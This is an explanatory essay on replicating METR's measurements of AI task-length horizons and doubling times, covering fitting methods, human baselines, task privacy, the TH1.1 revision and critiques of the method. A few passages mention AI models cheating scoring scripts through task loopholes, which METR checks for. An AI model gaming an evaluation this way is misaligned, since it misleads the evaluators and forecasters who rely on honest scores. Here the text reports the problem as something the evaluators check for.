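# Replicating measurements of AI capability trends: task-length horizons and doubling times

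## What a task-length horizon measures and what it means to replicate one

In March 2025 METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that measures what advanced AI systems can do, reported that the length of software task the best models could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By length METR meant *human time*, the time a skilled person needs for the task. A model's *50% time horizon* is the human time at which it has an even chance of success, and the *doubling time* is how long the horizon of the best models takes to double. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, put GPT-2, a model from 2019, at 2 seconds and OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, at about 110 minutes. (Those two numbers, and the study's other results below, come from the paper's current version. METR has retitled it and added models, o3 among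 them, since March 2025.)

Forecasters adopted task-length horizons because ordinary benchmarks are poorly suited to forecasting. A benchmark score is the percentage of a fixed set of problems that a model solves. Models soon solve nearly all of them, and no such percentage puts GPT-2 and o3 on a single scale, as a horizon measured in hours does. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), called human time a common currency for very different tasks and took the clean trend line as a sign that METR was measuring something real.

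People also extend the trend line to make forecasts. Kwa and colleagues extended theirs to a horizon of one working month (167 hours) and got a central date of mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) assessed the year's progress by comparing doubling times of about 135 days in 2025 and 185 in 2024 with 210 historically. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, extends the line to horizons of a workday, a workweek, a workmonth and a workyear. Ramez Naam writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the AI 2027 scenario and its authors' later updates build on the same concept and data.

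METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page with the group's current estimates, corrects several ways people often misread time horizons. A two-hour horizon describes how hard a task the model can manage, not how long it can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. A thousand one-hour problems also don't make a thousand-hour task, since a thousand workers could take one each.

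### How METR made the measurement

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks from three sets. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning that take humans from 1 minute to 30 hours. In one 56-minute HCAST task, the solver writes a program to convert data from one format to another, inferring the rules from examples. RE-Bench supplied 7 research problems in machine learning, each rated at eight hours. The other 66 tasks, called Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), are single steps that take 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. A script scores every task.

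METR added the SWAA tasks because its first trend estimate was unreliable. Using only HCAST and RE-Bench, the team had measured nine models from 2023 and 2024 and found that the horizon doubled about every six months. When they kept only the 2024 models, it doubled about every three months. To extend the series back to GPT-2 and GPT-3, they needed tasks short enough for those models to have a chance. They wrote these tasks before seeing how any model did on them.

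METR timed professionals with about five years of experience on average, collecting over 800 attempts (human baselines) that totaled 2,529 hours. For the SWAA steps, it used its own staff and a custom timer, because the ordinary set-up adds seconds of overhead to a two-second task. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, an average on a log scale that reduces the effect of one very slow person. For 21 HCAST tasks, the researchers estimated the time themselves. For RE-Bench, the time is fixed at eight hours, and a model passes if it matches the average score of people who spent seven to nine hours.

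The people timed were new to each task. When METR tried out issues from one of its own code repositories, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code, and the models' success rates fitted the contractors' times. So a two-hour horizon is closer to what a new hire can do in two hours than to what someone who knows the project can do. The times also exclude failed attempts, which favours quick people, especially on long tasks, where often fewer than half the attempts succeeded. Kwa and colleagues suspect that their human times for long tasks are too short. If so, they have underestimated the pace of progress.

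METR then tested 12 models that were at the frontier when released and 4 that were close to it. Each model ran inside a scaffold, software that lets it run commands and act over many steps, and made about eight attempts at each task. METR counted every attempt as a success or a failure. For tasks with a graded score, the pass mark represents human performance.

### The success curve

For each model separately, METR fitted a curve that relates a task's human time to the model's chance of completing it:

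p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the human time of the task, p is the chance of success, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For each model, the fit gives h, the 50% horizon, and β, the steepness of the curve. With natural logarithms, the formula is easier to read in terms of odds, as p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β, so the odds are even when t equals h.

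An 80% chance means odds of four to one. Setting (h/t)^β = 4 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon:

h₈₀ = h(1/4)^(1/β)

A model with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes has an 80% horizon of 15 minutes if β = 1, but about 8 minutes if β = 0.7. The lower β gives a flatter curve, which makes the model less reliable on tasks shorter than 60 minutes and more reliable on longer ones. On an eight-hour task, its chance of success is 19%, compared with 11% if β = 1. So two models with the same 50% horizon can be quite different to work with. In METR's data, the 80% horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter than the 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β between about 0.8 and 1.

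A 50% success rate is also an average over tasks on which a model's success rate varies widely. METR reports that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded in every attempt at roughly a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, failed in every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The measured horizon therefore depends a good deal on which tasks are in the suite, and running more attempts at the same tasks does not reduce that dependence.

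The formula resembles item response theory, the statistics behind many school tests. But item response theory estimates each question's difficulty from everyone's answers, while METR sets a task's difficulty equal to the log of the time it takes humans. This gives each model's horizon directly in minutes, regardless of which other models were tested, but it assumes that difficulty for AI rises linearly with log human time across the whole scale. Human time does predict success well overall (R² of about 0.8), but the suite has few tasks between 30 seconds, where SWAA ends, and about 4 minutes, where most of HCAST begins, and success rates jump across that gap. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, allowed this relationship to be nonlinear and found it nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes.

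### From horizons to a doubling time

Two models are enough for a rough doubling time. In January 2026 METR (2026) published a table of horizons on a revised suite of 228 tasks, known as TH1.1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released on 24 February 2025, has 60 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025, has 320. The ratio is 5.3, and since log₂ 5.3 is about 2.4, the horizon doubled 2.4 times in 273 days, or once every 113 days. (METR corrected a mistake in its fitting in March 2026, so its later values differ somewhat.)

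o3 came out between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, on 16 April 2025, and has a horizon of 121 minutes in the same table. The horizon doubled in about 50 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to o3, then once every 158 days from o3 to Opus 4.5. The pace of AI progress need not have changed in April to produce this difference. Any single model can land a bit high or low by chance, and a doubling time calculated from only two models includes all of that variation.

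A line through many models averages it out. Kwa and colleagues regressed the log of the horizon on release date for the frontier models:

log h = a + b × (release date), so that the doubling time is (log 2)/b

The estimated doubling time for 50% horizons was 207 days, or a bit under seven months. An exponential trend fitted well (R² of at least 0.96), while linear and hyperbolic trends fitted poorly. The 80% horizons gave a doubling time of 204 days, so using 50% instead of 80% hardly affects the growth rate.

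The doubling time depends heavily on the start date. In METR's January 2026 figures, it is 196 days for a trend line that begins in 2019 and 89 days for one that begins in 2024. The original study already contained a hint of this speed-up, but *METR time horizons now 10x year* points out that the hint rested on only six data points. A doubling time is hard to use without its start date, and reports sometimes confuse the figures. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says the original chart showed a doubling every four months, but the original figure was seven. Even "seven months" can refer to several exact values: 207 days in the main text of the current paper, 218 in a worked example in its appendix, and 196 after METR added models up to November 2025.

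Kwa and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days for their 207-day doubling time. They calculated it with a bootstrap, which estimates how much a result would change if the data had come out a little differently. They drew task families (groups of similar tasks) at random from the suite, putting each one back after drawing it, so some families appeared more than once and others not at all. They did the same with the tasks inside each family and the attempts at each task, then refitted every success curve and the trend line. They repeated this 10,000 times, and the interval is the middle 95% of the resulting doubling times.

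METR's interval covers chance variation in which tasks are in the suite and in how the attempts went. It does not cover error in the human times, which the procedure treats as exact, or the choice of models, which stays the same in every round of resampling. The procedure also assumes that the suite contains the right kind of task. Other people's intervals on the same data can cover different sources of error. *The Customer Is the Builder* resamples models but not tasks, so its interval is not comparable to METR's, though the two may look alike on a chart.

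### Level and growth rate

A time-horizon chart contains two claims, one about the horizon's level (how long it is at a given date) and one about its growth rate (how fast it lengthens). An error can affect only one of them. For example, if every horizon is too long by a factor of three, each point on a log scale is too high by the same constant, so the whole line moves up but its slope doesn't change.

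In METR's January table, the 95% interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet runs from 32 to 106 minutes and the one for Opus 4.5 from 170 to 729, so neither horizon is precise. If both true horizons are at the bottom of their intervals, the doubling time between the two models is 113 days, and if both are at the top, it is 98. It changes much more if they are at opposite ends, to about 60 days with Sonnet at the bottom and Opus at the top, or about 400 with the positions reversed. Kwa and colleagues argue that the errors are mostly shared, because a suite that happens to be easy for AI raises every model's measured horizon, and they therefore trust the slope more than any one horizon.

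That argument fails for an error that grows or shrinks along the series, and the study contains an example. As a check, the team applied its method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug fixes from open-source projects with estimates of how long each should take. The horizon there doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. The time estimates probably explain part of the difference. METR's contractors took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four fixes labelled as under 15 minutes. The geometric mean is 33 minutes, but the analysis had assumed 4. The estimates were about right for two fixes labelled one to four hours. Underestimating times only for easy tasks shortens the horizons of weak models but not strong ones, which makes the trend steeper. Claude 3 Opus's horizon was nearly eight times shorter on SWE-bench Verified than on METR's tasks, while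 o1's was slightly longer.

A long-range forecast usually depends more on the growth rate than on the current horizon. Kwa and colleagues start from o1's horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days. A horizon of one month of work is then eight doublings, or 4.8 years, away. If the true starting horizon is half as long, the forecast date is 0.6 years later, but if the true doubling time is twice as long, the date is 4.8 years later.

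This comparison assumes that both errors are the same size, but in practice they differ. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, refitted METR's data to include the uncertainty in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in human time as large as the typical spread between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Over eight doublings of 207 days each, a 10% error in the growth rate shifts the date by five or six months, and an error of a factor of 2.3 in the level shifts it by about eight. With errors of those sizes, a forecaster who knows only that the doubling time is robust is missing the larger source of error, which is the level.

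### Kinds of check

People use the word "replication" for activities that differ widely in which parts of METR's work the checker reuses and which parts the checker redoes.

| Check | Tasks and human times | Model attempts | Statistics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running the published code | METR's | METR's | METR's |
| Reanalysis | METR's | METR's | new |
| Repeat measurement | the same or mostly the same | new | usually the same |
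| Extension | new | new | usually the same |
| Prediction of later results | usually the same | new, on later models | fixed beforehand |

The easiest form of replication is to run the published code. METR has put its analysis code and data online, and anyone who reproduces the published horizons from them confirms that the numbers follow from the data, with no copying errors or unrecorded steps. But rerunning the code also repeats any bugs in it. The mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 was in the regularization, a term that keeps a fitted curve from going to extremes, and rerunning the old script would have produced the same error. Finding such a mistake requires reading the code or writing a new version.

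In a reanalysis, the checker writes a new version of the analysis and usually changes an assumption on purpose. Nguyen and Fithian changed the shape of the success curve. ErnestScribbler stopped treating human times as exact and found that the intervals around the horizons should be 14% wider. ErnestScribbler also found that counting people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. Reanalysis is the way to find results that depend on one statistical choice and intervals that are too narrow, but it cannot recover data that METR never recorded or released. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, the human times for those tasks are too short compared with the rest, the doubling time is wrong, and reanalyses could all agree while sharing the error. ErnestScribbler identifies this possible bias but cannot test for it with the public data, and has asked METR for the data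 that would settle the question.

Repeating a measurement with new attempts by the models can expose a fluke in the first attempts, a scaffold that held some model back, or a score that a model got by cheating the scoring script. If the tasks stay the same, any errors in the human times remain, as does any oddity in how METR chose its tasks. Agreement between the two measurements can also look stronger than it is. Most of METR's new horizons in January 2026 fell within the old confidence intervals. But those intervals describe how results might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, as METR notes about the doubling times, and 155 of the 228 tasks came from the old suite (53 of them with changes). With that much overlap, the two results should be closer together than the intervals allow.

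An extension measures horizons on new tasks, often in another kind of work, with their own human completion times. If the growth rate is similar there, it is much harder to attribute to a peculiarity of METR's task suite. Disagreement is harder to interpret. A shorter horizon in another field does not contradict METR, which expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. A different growth rate is more concerning, but the SWE-bench Verified result shows that the time estimates alone can produce one.

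Extensions can also share a limitation with the original. Nearly all of them need self-contained tasks that can be scored without much dispute, and ordinary work is seldom like that. Kwa and colleagues examined this by rating their HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as unclear scoring or an environment that changes by itself. For tasks of the same length, each extra point was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower. Progress over time was about equal in the messier and cleaner halves, which is some reassurance about the growth rate. However, no task in the suite scored above 8 out of 16, and the team estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

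METR has since moved in that direction by adding longer and more open-ended tasks in its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America reports that models had to design new AI evaluations in one of these tasks, and that METR's staff considered none of the results useful. Naam goes further, arguing from data released by OpenAI and Google that horizons on those companies' real internal work are far shorter than the chart suggests, and that OpenAI's horizons grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of the chart predict.

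The last kind of check is to fix the trend line first and then compare it with later results. Kwa and colleagues did a version of this retrospectively. The trend from 2023 to 2025, without the SWAA tasks, gave a doubling time of 172 days, which is within the margin of error of the full series' 207 days. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a forecaster who now works at METR, gives a forward-looking example. The 2019 to 2025 trend implied a best horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026, and within about a month of making forecasts for software engineering, the forecaster found them much too conservative.

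Testing a trend line's predictions against new results is the best protection against a line chosen to suit the past, and it is the only one of these checks that can detect a change of pace after the original data end. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the TH1.1 tasks, so forecasts beyond that point can't be reliably tested. *The Customer Is the Builder* follows METR's rule and leaves models above 16 hours out of its fit. That is reasonable for each model individually, but it removes points because they are high, which will tend to make the fitted growth look slower than it is. A successful prediction also doesn't rule out errors that affect early and late measurements in the same way, so a line could accurately forecast METR's next ten results and still be a poor guide to how much of a programmer's week a model can take over.

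## What an outside group needs to repeat the measurement

To measure a time horizon from scratch, a group needs tasks, measurements of how long people take to complete them, models to test, software to run the models in, and code to fit the curves. METR publishes its analysis code and the results of its model runs but keeps most of its tasks private. An outsider can redo the statistics fairly easily, but has to rebuild most of the rest or take it on trust.

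### Run data and code

METR's run data are a table with one row per attempt. Nguyen and Fithian rebuilt METR's chart for 228 tasks and 26 models using only five things from each row: the model, the task, the attempt number, whether the attempt succeeded, and the task's human time. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that a similar analysis of the original 2025 data, by someone who had written one of METR's tasks, reproduced the headline result.

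Computing power is not much of an obstacle. Thomas Kwa, in a research note for METR, estimates that the full pipeline runs about 300,000 logistic fits, but most of those are for the confidence intervals. Estimating only the horizons takes one two-parameter fit per model.

The research organisation Epoch AI also publishes time horizons on its page *METR Time Horizons*, but it takes the numbers directly from METR's analysis, so the page is not a second measurement.

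### The tasks

By METR's count, the instructions and solutions are public for 34 of the 228 tasks in TH1.1 (15%): 1 of the 66 SWAA tasks, 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks and all 5 RE-Bench tasks.

METR keeps some of its tasks private because language models train on text from the web, and a model may remember the answer to a task if the solution is online. This would affect the growth rate of measured time horizons as well as their level, since newer models have had more chance to see any given task. METR also compresses the RE-Bench solutions into zip files to stop automated scraping, asks developers not to train on its public tasks, and runs open-weight models on private tasks only through hosting companies it trusts not to keep data.

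The drawback is that nobody outside METR can run a new model on the other 85% of the tasks, or check that the instructions were clear and the scoring script worked. Most of the tasks changed or dropped in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had confusing descriptions, scoring errors or loopholes that made cheating easy. The task contributor also found that METR's data listed 18 hours for the easy version of the contributor's task and 10 for the hard version.

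An outside group that used only the public tasks would get a less precise measurement. One of the METR study's authors, replying to the contributor, estimated that cutting the original suite from 170 tasks to 32 widens the error bars by a factor of √(170/32), or 2.3. The same calculation for the 34 public tasks in TH1.1 gives 2.6. Only one of those 34 is a SWAA task, and models older than GPT-4 can do almost none of the tasks outside SWAA.

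It is also unclear how private the private tasks are. A task in HCAST is labeled "fully private" only if, as far as METR knows, neither the problem nor the solution is online. The contributor's reanalysis found 32 such tasks among the original 97, which leaves 65 that are not fully private. METR counts only 28 HCAST tasks as public, probably because it includes only tasks that it has released itself. Removing the public tasks changes most models' 50% horizons by no more than 5 to 10%, but if the count is that narrow, the remaining tasks still include some built on problems that other people had already put online.

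### The human times

METR recruited its HCAST baseliners mainly through its employees' professional networks. They worked in the same environment as the models, and METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. They could not use AI tools, although RE-Bench baseliners could, which may have raised the score a model has to match on RE-Bench.

Each task typically has about four human attempts, and METR takes the geometric mean of the completion times from the successful ones. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the geometric mean is four hours and the ordinary mean is five. Across METR's data, the ordinary mean would be about 25% higher. Either mean is reasonable, but two groups that choose differently will get different horizons from the same completion times.

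METR leaves out failed human attempts, partly because people often failed for reasons that don't apply to a model, such as boredom, interruptions or the wrong expertise. The alternative is survival analysis, which treats a failed three-hour attempt as evidence that the task takes more than three hours, and so raises the estimated human times. ErnestScribbler's refit counted the failures and produced considerably longer horizons.

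Kwa and colleagues also calculated a time horizon for the human baseliners. It was about an hour and a half, well below the eight hours per task that METR was willing to pay for. The team considers this figure artificially low because the pay scheme encouraged people to give up on a difficult task and start another. A human failure in these data therefore often means that the person moved on, so comparing it with a model's failure makes little sense.

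Some tasks have no usable human attempt. By Nguyen and Fithian's count, their share has grown from about 12% of the original suite to 29% of TH1.1. A researcher estimates how long these tasks take, perhaps with help from an expert, informal test runs or similar tasks. One contributor says METR based an estimate mainly on the hours reported by a tester whom the contributor had recruited, and that both of them earned more if the number was higher. Where METR has both an estimate and a measured time, 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the measured time.

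Random errors of that size mostly cancel out across many tasks, but a consistent error in the long tasks would not. Most of the longer tasks lack baselines, according to Kwa's note. His colleague Tom Cunningham has pointed out that METR could therefore be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

### Witkin's case against the baselines

The harshest criticism of these human completion times is Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, published in the magazine Transformer in January 2026. He argues that METR timed too few people, recruited them from its own network, paid them in a way that rewarded slowness, and gave them tasks they lacked the background to do quickly. METR did not comment before publication, but its paper and Kwa's note address most of these points.

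Witkin is right that the sample is too limited to establish how long humans in general take. METR's 286 successful HCAST and RE-Bench attempts average about three per task, and many were by the same people. Kwa concedes that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster, but he thought it was most important to apply the same conventions throughout.

I find the argument about pay less convincing, or rather, it depends on a condition that Witkin doesn't discuss.

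METR paid people $50 to $100 an hour to work on its tasks, plus a bonus for success and a larger one for the fastest person on each task. Witkin reasons that most people had little hope of the speed bonus and so earned more by taking longer. This holds for someone with no other task to move on to. Someone with another task waiting earns less by going slowly, because the next task pays the same hourly rate and offers a new chance of a bonus. Kwa and colleagues describe the opposite incentive, to guess quickly or give up early.

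The two sides mostly agree about background knowledge. METR's staff watched 50 recordings and saw that, on 5-to-15-minute tasks, people spent 25 to 75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. METR accepts that its times are probably longer than an expert would need in an ordinary job.

The main dispute for forecasts is whether the errors are proportionally the same for short and long tasks. If they are, the growth rate is unaffected. Witkin thinks they aren't, because an expert can't save much time on a very short task but may save a lot on a long one. If so, METR has overstated the length of long tasks the most, and the true doubling time is longer. Time lost on instructions has the opposite effect, because it inflates short tasks the most and makes growth look too slow.

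Kwa argues that the tasks span such a wide range of lengths, roughly a factor of 10,000, that even an error that varies with task length would hardly change the doubling time. From GPT-2's 2 seconds to o3's 110 minutes is 11.7 doublings. If METR has overstated the times for the longest tasks by a factor of four relative to the shortest, that removes two doublings, and the doubling time rises from 207 days to about 250. But there are only 2.4 doublings from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5. If the times at five hours are too long by a factor of two relative to those at one hour, the doubling time over that stretch rises from 113 days to about 193, and most of the apparent speed-up disappears. Kwa's argument therefore defends the seven-month trend well but the faster recent figures poorly.

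Witkin also objects, correctly, that METR's confidence intervals ignore error in the human times. In replies to readers at Transformer, he says that the graph should not change anyone's beliefs at all. This is too strong for the long-run trend. The true doubling time could be twice METR's only if the human times for the shortest and longest tasks were off by nearly sixtyfold relative to each other. One reader suggested that he write down how he expects other baseliners to do and ask METR or another group to test those predictions. The 28 public HCAST tasks would be a good place to start.

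### Models that no longer exist

A group with its own tasks and human completion times still needs a series of models to run, and companies withdraw old ones. OpenAI no longer offers GPT-3 or the GPT-3.5 versions in METR's series. METR had to use substitutes, davinci-002 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which OpenAI advertises as equally capable, and plotted them at the originals' release dates. If the substitutes are better than the originals, the early horizons are too long and METR has underestimated growth.

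An outside group can't run models that have been withdrawn. It can reanalyse METR's old runs of them but can't test them on new tasks, so its trend data has to start later. According to a METR author, starting at GPT-4 left about a third of the original six-year span, which tripled the error in the slope. The group can still run models with downloadable weights, such as GPT-2.

### Scaffold, attempts and token budget

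METR first tries a new model on a small development set, where staff choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. They then run each main task six times (about eight in the original study), look for cheating, and check whether the model had enough tokens. The process takes at least one to two weeks per model.

A measured horizon depends on both the model and the scaffold it runs in. If the scaffold software garbles a command, the attempt fails and the measured horizon gets shorter. METR has found no significant difference between its own scaffolds and the commercial Claude Code and Codex, but another group's scaffold could easily be worse. Since TH1.1, METR has run its evaluations on Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute, so outsiders can at least use the same infrastructure.

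The token budget can also distort the growth rate. Long tasks usually require more text, so a tight cap causes more failures on them. Since weak models fail those tasks anyway, the cap mainly takes successes away from strong models, which makes progress look slower than it is. If a report doesn't state the cap, readers can't distinguish this effect from a real slowdown.

A seventh or eighth attempt at a task adds little, so a group on a small budget should spend its money on more tasks. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that about 60% of model–task pairs would give the same result every time if attempts were independent, but in METR's data 83% do. The group should also say how it combines attempts, because counting a task as solved when any one of eight succeeds gives a longer horizon than averaging the eight results.

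### What it costs

Most of the expense is human labor. METR had spent over $150,000 on baselining by the original study, not counting infrastructure or payments for writing tasks. A commenter on *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, who appears to work at METR, says the still incomplete baselines for HCAST and RE-Bench took several researcher-years.

Running the models costs much less than paying people to do the same tasks. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that current frontier models complete tasks at their 50% horizon for roughly 3% of what a human would cost. At that rate, eight attempts cost about a quarter as much as one person's attempt. An individual can afford a small study, and Sean Peters paid for his own measurements on cybersecurity tasks. Long tasks are harder to make, and METR's Lawrence Chan says that money is not the only difficulty.

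### How few tasks decide a result

Even in a suite of 170 tasks, only a few have much effect on any one model's estimated horizon. In *How to game the METR plot*, the LessWrong user shash42 (2025) points out that the best models' horizons in 2025 lay between one and four hours, and that METR had just 14 tasks in that range. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of the one-to-two-hour tasks but failed all six of the two-to-four-hour ones, most of which were cybersecurity contests. Those failures helped pull its fitted horizon down to 59 minutes.

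If tasks are spread evenly on a log scale of length, each extra task solved raises the horizon by the spacing between neighbouring tasks. Fourteen tasks over two doublings is seven per doubling, so one more success multiplies the horizon by 2^(1/7), a rise of about 10%, and two raise it by 22%. At METR's seven-month doubling time, each task corresponds to a month of progress. This calculation ignores the lower weights METR gives to tasks in large families. A 10 or 20% gap between two models therefore means very little, but one or two lucky successes can't produce a fivefold rise.

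Deliberate training could have a larger effect. HCAST's paper describes the topic of every task, and shash42 notes that a company could collect similar cybersecurity and machine-learning problems and train on them. Although shash42 doesn't accuse anyone of doing this to improve a METR score, companies want those skills anyway, so horizons may grow faster on METR's tasks than on work that nobody is training for.

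shash42 also suspects that the exponential trend comes almost automatically from the logistic curve. This part of the argument is weaker. METR fits each curve without using the model's release date, so if models had stopped improving for a year, the horizons would have stayed flat. A METR employee, commenting on shash42's post, got an exponential trend from a different curve as well.

One of the METR paper's authors agreed in the same discussion that the number and distribution of tasks is among the main reasons people overrate time horizons. TH1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. The increase helps, but a few tasks can still have a large effect on a model's horizon. Leaving out the public tasks cuts Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, almost entirely because of the five RE-Bench tasks.

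### What a replicable report would publish

- The result of every attempt, with the exact model version, the date and any score that reviewers changed.
- The number of tasks in each range of human time, and a public sample from each range. For private tasks, a cryptographic fingerprint would let the group prove later that it hadn't altered them.
- Every human attempt, including failures, with an anonymous code for the person, how the group recruited and paid people, and which times are estimates.
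- The scaffold's code, the number of attempts per task and the rule for combining them.
- The token and time limits, and how many attempts ran into them.
- The analysis code, with the settings used for the published figures.

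## METR's repeat measurements, and the limit its tasks have reached

METR has the private tasks, the human times and the records of its earlier runs, so it can repeat its measurement far more easily than an outsider. It did so in January 2026 with TH1.1, for which it revised the task suite, switched to different software for running the models, and remeasured 14 of its 33 models.

METR added 73 tasks, dropped 15 and edited 53. It changed only the definition of 27 edited tasks, only the human time for 13, and both for the other 13. All the new tasks come from HCAST. They were left out of the original study and passed METR's quality checks later.

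METR skipped the other 19 models for several reasons. Companies had withdrawn some of them. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed large changes to the scaffold, and others had been too far behind the frontier at release to affect the trend.

### Why the trend line got steeper

The new horizons were shorter for old models and longer for recent ones. The table gives both values, in minutes, for seven models.

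| Model | Release | TH1 | TH1.1 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (0314) | March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (1106) | November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

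For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 to 131 days. METR calls this 20% faster progress, but the number of doublings per year rose by 26%, from 2.2 to 2.8.

The arithmetic of a fitted line explains why. With x for a model's release date and y for the log of its horizon, the slope is

b = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)yᵢ / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

where x̄ is the average release date. Models older than the average have a negative weight, so shortening their horizons makes the line steeper. Newer models have a positive weight, so lengthening theirs also makes it steeper.

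A line through only the seven models in the table has a doubling time of 174 days with the old values and 138 with the new ones. The drop is about as large as in METR's own comparison, so METR's use of fewer models the second time doesn't explain it. Updating only the two GPT-4 versions gives 146 days, while updating only the other five models gives 163. Most of the steepening therefore comes from GPT-4, which METR now rates as weaker than before.

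*METR time horizons now 10x year* describes METR's much faster estimates of AI progress as the most relevant news in TH1.1. The estimated rate did rise, but mainly because the starting point in 2023 was lower. Recent models hardly contributed to the increase. The estimate for Opus 4.5, the best model in the table, rose by 11%, or about three weeks of progress at the new rate.

Revising the task suite still changes forecasts, even though the models are the same. Going from Opus 4.5's 320-minute horizon to a working month of 167 hours takes five doublings. At the original suite's doubling time of 165 days, that would happen in February 2028. At the revised suite's 131 days, it would happen in September 2027, more than five months earlier.

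### Why this is only a partial replication

METR left 102 of the 155 tasks shared by the two suites unchanged, including any errors in their human times. These 102 make up 45% of TH1.1. The 73 added tasks come from the same collection and use the same conventions for timing people and scoring models, so they can't expose a problem with those conventions either.

METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell more than one would like, given that fewer than a third of the tasks were new. The new estimate of 131 days is barely inside the original interval of 129 to 211 days. For models since 2024, the doubling time fell by a similar proportion, from 109 to 89 days.

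METR's explanation is that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for what belongs in the suite. It considers the new suite better and accepts that the quantity it measures has changed a little. That is reasonable for METR's purposes, but forecasters have more reason for concern. One careful team chose twice from its own pool of tasks and got growth rates a quarter apart, and other teams' choices could easily produce larger differences.

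The long-run figure looks far more stable, at 196 days with both the old and new suites, largely because the two estimates share data. METR did not remeasure any model from before 2023. It combined the TH1 values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with new values for later models. GPT-2 and GPT-3 have the most weight in the slope because their release dates are furthest from the average.

New runs of those three models would probably not have changed much, because the models can do almost nothing outside the SWAA tasks and METR added only HCAST tasks. But this is a guess, since METR didn't do those runs, and the 196-day figure shouldn't count as a second, independent result.

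The joined series also bends more, because GPT-4's lower estimate means slower growth from GPT-2 to 2023 and faster growth afterwards. METR found that a straight line fits slightly less well than before. Any argument from this chart that progress sped up after 2023 therefore depends quite heavily on METR's estimate for GPT-4.

### Vivaria against Inspect

METR built its old software, Vivaria, in-house in 2023. In moving to Inspect, it risked mixing up two effects, since a horizon might change because of the new tasks or because the new software helps or hinders a model. METR therefore ran five models on the old tasks with both programs, and three of them on the new tasks with both. The horizons, again in minutes:

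| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | – | – |

On the old tasks, METR compared each model's scores task by task. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria, and the other three models showed no significant difference. METR thinks those two performed slightly better because of Vivaria's scaffold, including its prompts. It also checked whether the move to Inspect had broken any individual tasks. Scores were higher with Vivaria on 51 tasks and with Inspect on 31, but only three of the differences were statistically significant, and METR found no pattern in the outliers.

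Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose by 34% with Inspect, although its average score did not change significantly. Horizon estimates are noisy, and a few different outcomes on tasks near the model's limit are enough to cause a change of this size.

Three models were measured with every combination of old and new tasks and software, so the effects of the two changes can be roughly separated. With the old tasks and Vivaria, o3's horizon was about 10 times GPT-4o's. Changing only the software raises that ratio to 13, changing only the tasks raises it to 19, and changing both raises it to 24. Most of the increase came from the tasks, as METR concluded, though the software also contributed.

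METR ran the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on the new tasks with Vivaria, before OpenAI withdrew the model. Its horizon still fell by 35%, so the move to Inspect can't explain the drop.

### Running out of hard tasks

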